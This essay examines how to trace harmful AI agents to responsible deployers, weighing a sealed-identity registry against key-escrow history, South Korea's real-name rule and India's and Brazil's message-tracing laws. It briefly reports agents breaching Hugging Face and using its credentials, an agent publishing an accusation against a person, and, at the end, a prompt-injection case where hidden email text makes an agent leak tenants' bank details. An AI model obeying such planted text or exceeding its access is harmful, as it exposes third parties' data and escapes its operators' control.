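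Hacking victims are in a similar position, because an intruder looks for ways around a service's limits. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by asking OpenAI's agents to confirm each step. Credentials with narrower permissions might have reduced what the agents could reach, and OpenAI could have restricted its own agents more tightly. These are good reasons to use limits, but limits do not compensate anyone harmed when they fail.

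Making providers liable would have helped Hugging Face, since OpenAI had the records and the money. Whether it would have helped Shambaugh is less clear, because the operator of MJ Rathbun switched among several companies' models, and each company could argue that its model had contributed little. If a deployer runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider holds an account record or sees the requests, so the victim would still have to find the deployer.

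Srinivasan (2026) argues that policymakers should mandate traceability infrastructure before harms force courts to improvise. Receipts and logs kept by separate companies may not be enough. Each company has its own identifiers, authorisation language and retention rules, so a dispute can remain unresolved even if every company produces its records exactly as it stored them (Stuff, 2026). An unresolved dispute might be tolerable over a $30 shirt but not over a $40,000 transfer. A shared task reference would fix much of this problem for agents that carry one.

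Governments could set up a compensation fund for victims with no provider to sue, and charge AI companies for it. Many countries have similar schemes for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A fund could pay a hospital bill or repay stolen money, but it could not retract an accusation or switch off the agent that made it. Someone would still have to find the deployer, or get the companies that host the agent and its posts to act.

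## Would a store of deployers' identities repeat the dangers of key escrow?

Sealed identities require a store of names, mostly those of deployers whose agents will never hurt anyone. The US government planned a comparable store of encryption keys in 1993, and many cryptographers have argued ever since that such stores are too dangerous to build. The plan collapsed before the store grew large, so nobody knows how secure it would have been. Better evidence comes from wiretapping systems and identity databases that intruders broke into.

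### Inside the Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and AT&T agreed to use that instead. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, who was starting out as a researcher at AT&T at the time, describes the design:

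1. Each chip has a serial number and its own secret chip key. Two government agencies each store one share of the chip key.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agree on a session key, an 80-digit binary number that encrypts this call and no other.
3. The chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its chip key. It puts the copy in an access field, together with its serial number and a checksum, a short code for testing whether the field is valid. It then encrypts the whole field with a "family key" common to all the chips and sends it ahead of the call.
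4. The receiving chip tests the field and won't decrypt the call if the test fails.
5. Police with a court order record the call, open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
6. They send the serial number to the two agencies, and each returns its share. The police combine the shares into the chip key, use that to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

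The last step combines the shares like this:

chip key = share₁ ⊕ share₂

Here ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the two shares differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the shares are 1011 and 0110, the key is 1101. A thief who steals only 1011 learns nothing about the key, because every four-digit key is still equally likely.

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, describe using several key holders as a safeguard against abuse. At first all the holders were government bodies, though later versions of the policy added companies. The safeguard also stopped working once the agencies had answered a request, because police who had the chip key could decrypt any call they recorded from that device, whether or not the court order covered it.

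### A false field that passed the test

The access field had 128 bits: 32 for the serial number, 80 for the encrypted session key and 16 for the checksum. The receiving chip did not have the sender's chip key, so it could not check whether the session key inside the field was genuine. Blaze inferred that the chip relied on the checksum alone, which had only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values.

In 1994 Blaze tried this on a Tessera card, a related device for encrypting email and computer files. Blaze could submit made-up fields one after another and find one that the card accepted after about 65,000 tries, which a computer can make without supervision. A user who sent the false field would get the NSA's strong encryption, and the other person's device would work normally, but police who opened the field would find useless digits.

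AT&T objected that its telephones were different. According to an article archived by EFF, a spokesman said that a Clipper phone generates the field during a live call, where the user can't get at it. That is a fair point about AT&T's phones but a weaker one about key escrow, since the government wanted the system on computers too. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective, to secure calls while still allowing lawful wiretaps, and that nobody had to use it. This does not really answer Blaze, who had shown how users could keep the security while preventing the wiretaps.

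Blaze's trick hindered the police without exposing anyone's calls, so it is evidence that escrow is hard to enforce, not that a store of keys is easy to rob. The same trick would fail against a well-built agent registry, because a receiving service would check the registry's digital signature, which nobody can guess by trial and error. The service would still have a version of the receiving chip's problem, though. It could confirm that a sealed identity was properly issued, but would have to trust that the right name was inside.

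### The cryptographers' warnings

Blaze was also one of 11 specialists who wrote the best-known technical case against escrow, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They asked what any scheme would need to give police fast, secret access to everyone's encrypted data. They set aside the political arguments and did not assess particular schemes.

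Key escrow would need a store of keys, which would be worth attacking because a spy who broke into it might get the secrets of all its customers instead of just one company's. Abelson and colleagues added that every encrypted message would have to carry a pointer to whoever held its key, which would also show attackers which key holder to target.

The key store would also be complicated to run. US rules at the time required it to answer requests within two hours, day or night. In that time, staff would have to verify the police officer, the court order, the target and the dates, then find the key, send it securely and record what they had done. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request keys. Someone who stole an officer's signing key could use it to forge requests for other people's keys.

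Another worry was that staff might sell keys or surrender them to a blackmailer, or that a government might use its access to help its own country's companies. Safeguards would be expensive. Splitting each key between two holders would at least double the cost of storing it, since each share is usually as long as the key. And a holder that went bankrupt or sold itself to a competitor would still have everyone's keys.

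When the FBI and the British government renewed the demand, most of the same people returned to the subject in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper argued that escrow had become more dangerous because many services now create a key for each conversation and destroy it immediately afterwards. This practice, called forward secrecy, prevents an intruder who breaks in today from reading last year's messages. Escrow would require someone to keep the means of reading those messages, and Abelson and colleagues observe that if the police want to look back over a year, a year's worth of data is at risk.

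They also explained that the police's demand for rapid access might rule out the usual precautions. Security engineers normally store extremely valuable keys offline or split them among several people, and both methods slow access.

These arguments are about what would probably happen, and they come from experts in how secure systems fail. They are strongest against a scheme that must cover everyone, work in secret and respond to requests within hours. A registry of agents' deployers would have to cover nearly everyone to be much use, but it might not need the secrecy or the speed.

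### A hundred phones in Athens

In early 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded its telephone switches, the computers that connect calls, with new software from their manufacturer, Ericsson. The upgrade included a component that copies a suspect's calls to the police. Vodafone had not bought the companion program, which records the warrants staff enter so that auditors can compare them with the taps actually running. Its network could therefore tap phones, but the company had no ordinary way to notice when this was happening.

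*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the break-in from parliamentary testimony and company records. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software in three of Vodafone's exchanges. The software switched on the exchanges' tapping component for about 100 phones and sent copies of the calls to mobile phones the intruders had registered. They listened to the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

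Vodafone discovered the tapping by accident. In January 2005 a switch began reporting that some text messages were undelivered, and Ericsson traced the fault to software that neither company had authorised. Vodafone removed the software on 8 March, about seven months after the intruders had installed it (Abelson and colleagues say the tapping lasted ten months). Removing it so soon after the discovery probably alerted the intruders, and a later upgrade wiped some of the access logs. In December 2006 a Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. In 2007 Prevelakis and Spinellis still could not say who was responsible.

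The Greek case strongly supports the warning about complexity. Ericsson added the tapping function for lawful use, and although Vodafone was not using it, its presence gave intruders most of what they needed. Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA tested other switches built to allow government wiretaps, it found security problems in every one.

The Athens wiretapping is weaker evidence about a store of names, because the intruders got the live calls of 100 chosen people, not the records of every customer. But a registry would also be in danger if someone could run its lookup function without the lookup being logged. Buying Ericsson's audit program might not have been enough to prevent this in Athens, because the intruders' software also altered the switch's own list of what was running. A registry would do better to have another organisation record each lookup on separate machines.

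Abelson and colleagues report that between 1996 and 2006, people inside Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the tapping of 6,000 people, including judges, journalists and politicians, apparently for money. Stronger security against outsiders would not have stopped them, because they already had access.

### Salt Typhoon and the FBI's lists

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China, broke into at least nine large American telecoms companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of senior politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate (Gallagher, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, 2026). The campaign began in 2019. By August 2025 the FBI was warning that it had affected hundreds of American companies and reached more than 80 countries (Nusca, *‘Salt Typhoon’ hacking campaign spreads across the globe*, 2025).

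At several of the companies, the hackers also got into the "lawful intercept" systems, which hold the government's wiretap requests, according to Defense One (2025). In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests. A foreign intelligence service that knows whom the FBI is tapping can warn its spies.

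Public evidence shows that the Salt Typhoon hackers reached wiretap systems, but not that they got in through them. Critics of lawful access often cite the case as proof that access built for the police will also let in spies. Defense One reports that some of the flaws the hackers used dated back to 2018, and that many telecoms companies had never installed the available fixes. Officials told SecurityWeek that they thought the hackers wanted to gain deep access to the networks generally. The case is therefore good evidence that a store of sensitive records attracts capable thieves and that its owners may neglect routine maintenance, but it provides little evidence about whether the store made the rest of the network easier to enter.

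A smaller breach in 2026 more closely resembles the theft of a registry. On 17 February the FBI began investigating strange activity in a system that records which numbers a suspect's phone calls and which numbers call it. The intruders, whom investigators suspect of links to China, probably obtained the phone numbers of people under surveillance, though the breach does not seem to have involved recordings of conversations (Nextgov, *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, 2026). The system also held personal details identifying the people under investigation (Bloomberg, *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’*, 2026).

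A registry would create a list like this, because its record of legal orders would show which deployers the police were interested in. A criminal might pay more for those few thousand entries than for all the other names. The operator would need to guard this record at least as well as the names, and an auditor who could read it would become a target too.

Safeguards can also weaken after lawmakers have relied on them. CISA commissioned a report that warned in June 2022 of major structural weaknesses in American phone networks, then withheld it for four years (Gallagher). The Federal Communications Commission adopted security rules in response to Salt Typhoon and later rolled them back. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators proposed a voluntary replacement with best practices and independent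 certification. A deployer who hands over a name today depends on how the operator will behave under several future governments.

### A vault instead of a help desk

Supporters of lawful access can reply that Abelson and colleagues judged the most demanding version of it, and that a narrower scheme might be much safer. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, which set out eight questions for evaluating any specific proposal and made no recommendation for or against lawful access. The questions cover whether the proposal would work at the scale and speed its backers want; how it would affect security, privacy and rights, and commerce; what it would cost and who would pay; whether it fits existing law; how it would work internationally; and who would oversee it. Judging escrow by these questions means judging each design separately, and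 some designs will do better than others.

A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, went further in *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019). Its members included a former general counsel of the FBI and Susan Landau, who co-wrote *Keys under doormats*. The group did not endorse a design either, but it suggested setting aside messages in transit and discussing phones that the police had already seized. It wanted any means of opening one phone to be useless for opening another, so that there would be no master key to steal.

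Seized phones are a promising case for key escrow because a thief would need both the escrowed key and the phone. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive who spoke to the National Academies committee, proposed that each phone store its passcode in encrypted form and that the manufacturer keep the decryption key in a vault. To open a phone, police would bring the manufacturer the encrypted passcode and a court order. The phone would then stop working normally, so nobody could open it this way and return it without the owner noticing.

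A registry could copy most of this. It could encrypt each name separately and keep the decryption keys on machines with no internet connection. A request would have to include the pseudonym from the receiving service's records, so a dishonest clerk could not simply browse the names. The registry could also notify the deployer after each disclosure, unless a judge ordered a delay.

A store of deployers' identities could also divide its decryption key among more than two holders. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that lets, for example, any three of five holders rebuild a secret, while any two learn nothing about it. The five might be a court, a bank, a privacy regulator, a university and a consumer group. One corrupt or hacked holder couldn't open a record. Nor would the records become unreadable if one holder lost its share, as they would have if either of Clipper's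 two agencies had lost theirs.

This is a serious answer to the 1997 and 2015 papers, which acknowledge that splitting reduces the risk but express doubt that anyone could do it fast enough for the police and cheaply enough for everyone else. How fast a registry must respond is therefore one of the most important things for lawmakers to decide.

### How a name differs from a key

The main differences between the two kinds of store are these:

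| | Key escrow | Registry of sealed identities |
|---|---|---|
| What one legal order opens | With Clipper, every recorded call from one device | The name behind one pseudonym |
| What a full breach exposes | The content of any calls the thief has recorded | Every deployer's name, and the activities of any agent whose pseudonym the thief recognises |
| Repair after a breach | New keys protect future calls | New pseudonyms protect future visits, but the old links stay known |
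| Where the secret would be otherwise | On the users' own devices, often only briefly | Often with a bank or an AI company already |
| Speed | Two hours under US rules in the 1990s | Days or weeks for most lawsuits |
| Warning the person | Not before the wiretap ends | Possible before or after disclosure |

Unlike escrowed keys, a registry of deployers can't be used to decrypt messages, and a stolen name may not matter much until the thief connects it with something the agent did. For a purchase or a job application, the thief would also need the receiving service's records. But the agent MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh was public. If the agent's operator had been in a registry and the post had carried the matching pseudonym, a thief could have identified the operator using only the stolen registry and the post.

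A leak of deployers' identities is harder to recover from than a leak of escrowed keys. A company can replace a stolen key, although with Clipper this would have meant replacing a device that cost more than $1,000, and the thief could still have decrypted calls recorded earlier. A deployer can get a new pseudonym, but the leaked records would still link them to what their agents did under the old one. If an anonymous critic used an agent to publish documents about an employer, the employer could identify the critic at any time after the leak, even if the registry changed its keys. Abelson and colleagues similarly expected the theft of US government personnel records in 2015 to give outsiders leverage over officials for years.

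A registry, however, would collect fewer new secrets than key escrow. Without escrow, only the users would have had the key to a call, whereas many deployers' names are already on file with the company that runs the agent or the bank that pays for it. A registry would add the link between each name and the pseudonyms of that deployer's agents, and store these links in one place. Deployers who run open-weight models on their own machines have no such record, so the registry would create a new risk of exposure for them.

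A registry also has more time to answer requests. The victim of a fraudulent order can wait two weeks for a name. A company whose systems an agent is attacking can't wait that long, but it needs the agent stopped before it needs a name. If the registry can suspend an agent's credential immediately, as China's registration providers can, it can withhold the name while a court considers the request. Suspension would not stop an intruder that never showed a credential, but a faster lookup wouldn't identify that intruder either.

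A registry should also avoid storing the private keys with which agents sign, since it needs only the public keys. Abelson and colleagues wrote in their 1997 report that nobody has a legitimate need to recover a signing key, because its owner can revoke a lost one and get another. Stolen copies would make the agents' signatures worthless as evidence. A thief who stole the key the registry uses to sign credentials could forge new ones, but the registry could revoke them and start again, which it could not do after a leak of deployers' names.

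### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea has tried something close to sealed identities for people. From July 2007, its largest websites had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post a comment. Users typically gave their name and resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen. They could still post under a nickname, but the site kept their real identity on file, and the authorities could obtain it if a comment broke the law. In 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

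The rule was supposed to reduce abuse, but the measured effect was small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13% a year later. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know whether the rule caused even that drop. However, *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) found a significant fall in abusive behaviour overall, so it would be wrong to conclude that the rule had no effect.

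In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million accounts from SK Communications, which ran the South Korean web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, email addresses, and encrypted resident registration numbers and passwords. Korean websites had been collecting registration numbers for their own purposes for years, so the identity-verification rule was not solely to blame. But it gave large sites a legal reason to verify and keep identities when they might otherwise have begun to collect less data.

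The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It held that the rule restricted free expression and people's control over their personal data, and that the government had not shown enough public benefit to justify this. The court also noted that users could move to foreign sites. Koreans whose registration numbers had leaked could not apply for new ones until 2017, and applicants must show that the leak has harmed them or probably will.

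Agents differ from commenters in ways that could make a registry more worthwhile. People who post insults in anger aren't weighing the chance of a lawsuit, so they are a poor test of deterrence. A business deciding whether to test its sales agent might well weigh that chance. An agent can also cause much larger financial losses than a rude comment. Still, South Korea ran the closest thing to a national trial of sealed identities, and it produced a modest benefit and a very large leak within about four years.

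### A registry with 100 million names

Suppose a registry holds 100 million sealed identities and courts open 10,000 of them a year, or 0.01%. A thief who copied the whole store would get all 100 million, exposing 9,999 other people for each person whose name a court needed that year.

That percentage makes the registry look more wasteful than it is, because a sealed record may make a deployer more careful even if no court ever opens it. But South Korea's experience is a reason not to assume this effect is large.

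A rough way to compare the benefits with the danger is to ask how much each opened record would have to be worth. Leaving out deterrence and running costs, the registry does more good than harm if

10,000 × *B* > *b* × 100,000,000 × *h*

where *B* is the average benefit of opening a record, *b* the chance of a full breach in a year, and *h* the average harm to each person exposed. Dividing both sides by 10,000 gives *B* > 10,000 × *b* × *h*. If the chance of a breach is 1% and the average harm is $20, each disclosure has to be worth more than $2,000. That is plausible for a large fraud and absurd for a small one. With a 5% chance of a breach, the figure rises to $10,000. These inputs are invented, and an average of $20 could hide a few people who lose their jobs or their safety.

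Splitting the records between two holders changes *b*. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of a breach every year, and the breaches are independent. The chance that both lose their shares in the same year is 0.01%, a hundredth of the risk with a single holder. But a thief can steal one share and keep it until the other holder is breached. Over ten years, each holder has a 9.6% chance of a breach, so the chance that both suffer one is about 0.9%, roughly a tenth of the risk with a single holder. If the holders replace their shares every year, so that an old share can't be combined with a new one, the ten-year risk falls to about 0.1%.

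In practice the breaches would not be independent. Two holders that buy the same software are exposed to the same flaws, and two agencies of one government answer to the same ministers. Splitting also gives no protection against an improper order that both holders obey. At 10,000 disclosures a year, the staff would handle about 40 every working day, and their checks could easily become a formality.

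Deleting old records reduces the number that a thief can find. If the 100 million records built up evenly over five years and the registry kept only the last two years' worth, a breach would expose 40 million. But anyone who discovered a fraud after three years could no longer use the registry to identify the deployer. Deletion also works less well against an intruder who stays. An intruder who remained inside for seven months, as in Athens, could copy about 12 million more records as deployers registered, for a total of about 52 million. The registry would also have to delete the old records from its backups, which organisations often forget to do.

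With local storage, the companies that already know their customers would keep the names, and the registry would hold only a pointer to the right company. If 1,000 companies held 100,000 names each, a single breach would expose 0.1% of the total. But attackers would have 1,000 targets. If each company had a 1% annual chance of a breach, the expected number of people exposed would be a million a year, the same as for one central store with the same risk. Local storage makes a catastrophic breach less likely but does not reduce the average loss unless the companies are better at security or would have kept the names anyway.

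The best argument for local storage is that a breach of a central database would probably expose more people. But local stores can also be large. South Korea did not require a central database of commenters, yet the breach at one company, SK Communications, exposed about 35 million accounts. A few large AI companies could easily end up with similarly large stores of agent deployers' identities.

### Evidence that could change the answer

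In a 1992 warning about encryption, an FBI unit said that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible, according to Abelson and colleagues. US courts later began to report how often wiretaps encountered encryption. Blaze found that in the latest annual report at the time, investigators had encountered it in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it had not prevented them from recovering the evidence in any of the six. Encrypted messaging has become much more common since then, so these figures are no guide to the present, but counting how often the problem occurs is still a good method.

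Courts and police could publish a similar count of cases in which an agent caused serious harm and investigators could not find the deployer, even after using all the records that companies already had. Storing 100 million names would be hard to justify if there were a few dozen such cases a year, but it might be worth the risk of a breach if there were tens of thousands, most with large losses.

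The chance of a breach can also be roughly measured, because banks, domain-name registrars and national identity systems have held comparable records for decades. A researcher could catalogue their breaches and compare the stores that split or deleted their records with those that did not. The harm to the people exposed is harder to estimate, because a victim of blackmail or harassment may never learn where the information came from.

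Testing whether registration deters harm would require an experiment. A government could first require registration only for agents on services above a certain size, then compare those services with ones just below the threshold. South Korea's rule had a similar threshold. If harmful incidents fell noticeably on the larger services and did not move to the smaller ones, supporters would have the evidence that the Korean government lacked in court.

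## Does a trace lead to the responsible person?

A registry could keep every record safe and still lead a court to the wrong person. Governments faced this problem when they wanted to identify who first sent a harmful message. India made this tracing a legal requirement in 2021, and the arguments over its rule show several ways a trace can go wrong.

### India's rule on first senders

In 2018 rumours on social media led to lynchings in India, and in July the IT minister proposed tighter rules for online services. Grover, Rajwade and Katira (2021), in *The Ministry and the Trace*, recount that a draft that December would have required services to enable the "tracing out" of whoever created a piece of content. Critics found the draft vague, and the government made it more specific before issuing the final rules in February 2021. (Facebook India helped fund the article, which opposes the rule.)

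Rule 4(2) of the Government of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) covers "significant" services used mainly for messaging. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) from MeitY, India's IT ministry, a service is significant if it has five million registered users in the country. A court or an authorised government body can order such a service to identify the first originator of a message, and must attach an electronic copy of the message to the order. In ARTICLE 19's open letter *International group of organizations and individuals call on MeitY* (2022), 20 signatories objected that the government could therefore obtain a person's identity before a judge reviewed the request.

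The order must concern one of two groups of offences. The first is threats to India's sovereignty, security, foreign relations or public order, and incitement to them. The second is offences involving rape, sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material that carry at least five years in prison. An order is not allowed if a less intrusive method would identify the originator.

MeitY says it wants only the registration details of a message's first originator in India. For a message from abroad, that is the first sender inside India. The service does not have to disclose the contents of any message, anything else about the originator, or anything about other users. On WhatsApp, the registration details include a phone number. The police would still have to find out who holds the number, and then whether that person was using the phone.

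### A forged tag and an ambiguous fingerprint

The rule leaves each service to decide how to comply. One of the two main designs came from a Madras High Court case in which petitioners wanted social media accounts linked to government identity documents. The court ruled that out but became interested in whether WhatsApp could trace messages, and asked V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, for advice.

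On 31 July 2019, Kamakoti proposed tagging every message with the first sender's details, according to Communications Today's *WhatsApp Can Trace Message Origin, Says IIT-M Professor*. The tag would either be visible to every recipient or be encrypted, in which case WhatsApp would decrypt it when law enforcement demanded. It would stay with the message when someone forwarded it. Senders would also mark each message as forwardable or non-forwardable, and anyone who forwarded a non-forwardable message would become its originator.

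In a reply filed by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, IIT Bombay professor Manoj Prabhakaran argued that people could falsify the tags (reported in Anthony, *IFF Files IIT-Bombay Professor’s Submission In Madras HC*). WhatsApp similarly objected that criminals could use modified versions of the app to attach somebody else's phone number to a message (quoted in Internet Society, *Traceability and Cybersecurity*, 2020).

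WhatsApp can't catch a false tag just by knowing which account delivers each message. A forwarded message is supposed to carry another person's tag, and WhatsApp can't read the message to check whether it is really a forward. A criminal could therefore write a new rumour and send it as though a neighbour had written it.

A digital signature would make this harder, because if the neighbour's phone had to sign the text of the message, the criminal would need the neighbour's private key. The Internet Society describes Kamakoti's tags as signatures, so how easily they could be forged would have depended on what the phone signed and whether the other apps checked the signature. Even a sound signature wouldn't show who was holding the phone.

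In June 2026 Kamakoti, now the director of IIT Madras, demonstrated on Telegram how someone could replace a PDF already sent with a different document and keep the original timestamp (Business Today's *IIT Madras Director Exposes How Fake 'Paper Leak' Videos Can Be Created* (2026)). This weakness in Telegram doesn't show that the tags are flawed, but a court would still have to ask who could have altered the tag records.

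MeitY's FAQ suggests a different, hash-based design. Before encrypting a message *m*, the sender's app would compute a fingerprint H(*m*), and the service would store that fingerprint with the sender's account and the time. When the service received an order with a copy of a message, it would compute the copy's fingerprint and look for the earliest match.

ARTICLE 19 and the other signatories replied that the hashes WhatsApp and Signal generate also depend on the sender and recipient, so a forwarded message would have a new hash and the search would miss the original. This objection holds for the apps' existing hashes, but MeitY was describing a new hash that depends only on the unencrypted message. Even with that hash, a trivial edit would hide the connection between two messages, because "Hey There!!" and "hey there!" have different hashes. Anyone with access to the store could also hash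 a common phrase and list everyone who had sent it, as the Internet Society's *Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Environments* (2024) points out.

The two designs can also trace the same message to different people. In an example from the letter, user A sends an image to user B. A few days later, user C finds the same image on social media and shares it with three friends, and this second chain goes viral. Tags attached to the messages would lead the police to C, while fingerprints stored by the service would lead them to A, who sent the image first but had nothing to do with the viral chain. Rule 4(2) does not settle which of them is the "first originator".

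### The rule in court

WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. It argued that nobody can predict which message an order will concern, so it would have to make every message traceable. Its lawyers later said that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

The first reported attempt to use the rule against WhatsApp came in 2023. Police in the state of Tripura wanted to know who had started a viral post bearing the forged signature of the chief minister. According to a newspaper article carried by Magzter, a local court granted their request on 27 May, WhatsApp challenged the order in the Tripura High Court in September, and the High Court suspended it four days later. A forged official document is a fairly sympathetic case for tracing, but the suspension kept the police from testing whether a trace would have worked.

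The main challenge to the rule's lawfulness was still undecided when the Delhi High Court (2024) listed it that October with a similar petition from Facebook, more than three years after the rule took effect. The litigation has therefore produced plenty of expert argument about accuracy but no error rate from a working system.

### Brazil's forwarding records

Brazil's Senate tried to limit tracing to messages that many people had seen. In June 2020 it passed a bill on online disinformation that would have required messaging services to keep records of mass forwarding for three months. A message qualified if more than five users sent it to groups or broadcast lists within 15 days and it reached at least 1,000 people. The records would show who had forwarded the message, when, and how many people received it. Only a court could order the service to hand over the records.

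A service can't know in advance which messages will reach the threshold of a thousand recipients, so it would have to record every forwarded message from the start and delete most of the records later. Digital-rights groups and companies called this mass surveillance and objected that it would put people under suspicion for forwarding something popular. A working group in the lower house removed the clause in 2021.

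The Internet Society's 2024 briefing adds that messages can spread widely for good reasons, such as warning people about a storm. The records would also have been a poor guide to who wrote a message. They would have listed the people who forwarded it, and someone who forwards a rumour on the first day may have copied it from a website.

### What cryptographers tried

Cryptographers have looked for ways to expose less and to make forgery harder. The simplest of these is message franking, which Facebook introduced in 2016 for encrypted chats in Messenger. It lets a recipient report an abusive message and prove that the sender really sent it:

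1. The sender's app picks a random key *r* and computes a tag, *c* = H(*r*, *m*), from the key and the message. It encrypts *r* and *m* for the recipient and sends *c* alongside them.
2. Facebook can't read the message, but it can see *c* and knows which account is sending. It stamps *c*, the two accounts and the time with a secret key of its own.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that *c* matches it. If not, the app rejects the message.
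4. A recipient who wants to complain sends *m*, *r*, *c* and the stamp to Facebook. Facebook checks its stamp and recomputes the tag.

The recipient can't fake an abusive message, because it would have no valid stamp, and the sender can't deny a real one. But if Carol forwards a rumour to Dave and he reports it, Facebook learns only that Carol sent it to him. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (nadim.computer, 2021) argues that a service could build on franking to trace messages further back.

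In 2019 Nirvan Tyagi, Ian Miers and Thomas Ristenpart published a scheme called traceback, which follows a forwarded message to its source. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains a simplified version in Cryptography Engineering's *Thinking about traceability* (2021). Each time someone sends a message, their app encrypts a record of the sender and recipient with a new key. The service stores the encrypted record, and the recipient gets the key. When the recipient forwards the message, the new record also contains the key to the previous one. If the last recipient reports the message and hands over their key, the service can decrypt the last record, use the key inside it to decrypt the one before, and continue back to the first.

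Traceback handles forged tags better because the service links each record to the account that sent the message. A dishonest forwarder can break the chain, but then appears to be the source. The forwarder cannot blame a neighbour who never sent the message.

Green's main objection is that a trace identifies everyone who forwarded the message, which he calls "a recipe for persecuting innocent people". One version of the scheme also reveals who else received the message. Green adds that the scheme relies on most people using the official app. He argues that if the police can assume the originator also uses it, Kamakoti's simpler tag would be enough and would expose fewer people.

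Later schemes reveal less. In 2021 Charlotte Peale, Saba Eskandarian and Dan Boneh proposed source tracking, in which a report identifies the source of a forwarded message but not the people who passed it on. The following year Linsheng Liu and colleagues published FACTS, a system that reveals the originator only after enough users have complained about the same message. This protects the originator of an unpopular message from a single hostile recipient, but not from a group that agrees to complain together.

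| Design | What a trace reveals | Who learns it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamakoti's encrypted tag | The account marked as originator | The service, then the authorities | A legal demand |
| Stored fingerprints | The account with the earliest match | The service, then the authorities | An order with a copy of the message |
| Brazil's records | Accounts that forwarded a widely shared message | The service, then the court | A court order |
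| Message franking | One message and the account that sent it to the person complaining | The service | One recipient's report |
| Traceback | Every account on the path, and in one version all other recipients | The service | One recipient's report |
| Source tracking | The source account and the reported message | The service | One recipient's report |
| FACTS | The originating account and the message | The service | Enough complaints |

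The triggers in the last four rows are part of the design, but they don't control what happens afterwards. Once a service can identify a message's source from a report, a police officer who has received the message could report it, or a government could order the service to share the results.

### Where every message trace stops

All these designs identify an account that introduced, or appears to have introduced, a message into one system. They don't show whether the user wrote the message, copied it from another app or found it on a website. As Cryptography Engineering points out, many people save a file and upload it again instead of pressing "forward", which breaks the chain and may change the file slightly. Under Kamakoti's proposal, a person who copies and pastes a message legally becomes its originator, even if someone else wrote it.

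Software that recognises similar images could reconnect some of the broken chains, but the service would need access to fingerprints of everyone's files and still could not trace what happened outside its own network. The first sender on WhatsApp may have been passing on what looked like a sincere warning, and a later user may have added the false detail that started a riot.

A case from the Indian state of Kerala shows how much harm it can do to name the wrong person. The day before Kerala voted in the 2024 general election, a screenshot circulated of a WhatsApp message in which Mohammed Kasim, a student leader, seemed to call a candidate a "kafir", or unbeliever. Police opened a case against Kasim that night. Investigators later examined his three phones and found that the message had come from none of them and that the WhatsApp group in the screenshot had never existed. Onmanorama's *SIT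 clears MSF leader in 'Kafir Screenshot' case* (2026) reports that investigators dropped Kasim from the case about two years after it began. The police had told the state's High Court much earlier that they had no evidence linking him to the screenshot.

Supporters of tracing could fairly cite this case. The police relied on a name in a picture, and nobody traced the image. If WhatsApp could have identified the first account to send it, the investigation might have turned away from Kasim within days. Investigators have since arrested a local politician from a rival party, whom they suspect of making the screenshot. But a trace would have produced only a lead here too, since whoever made the image could have given it to someone else to post. Kasim's two years as a suspect are also a reason to ask how quickly a system can correct its mistakes.

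### Stolen keys and planted instructions

A trace of an AI agent also ends at the first account in the available records. Whether that account belongs to the person responsible depends on what went wrong.

Stolen credentials are the agents' version of a forged tag. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an attacker can steal an agent's credentials or abuse its access to tools without changing the underlying model. The signature then verifies, and the trace leads to the victim. This could have happened in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's own credentials, so anything they did with them would have appeared under Hugging Face's accounts. Tying a token to a private key stops a thief who has copied only the token, but not one who has taken over the machine that stores the key.

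A trace can also miss the responsible person when someone plants instructions in what an agent reads. Suppose a letting agency's AI agent reads an email apparently from a tenant, and obeys hidden text telling it to forward the other tenants' bank details. A trace from the stolen details would correctly lead to the agency, but the person who wanted them stolen wrote the email. The tenants may still have a claim against the agency for giving its agent access to both strangers' emails and bank details, but the police would also need to trace the email to find the person who sent it.

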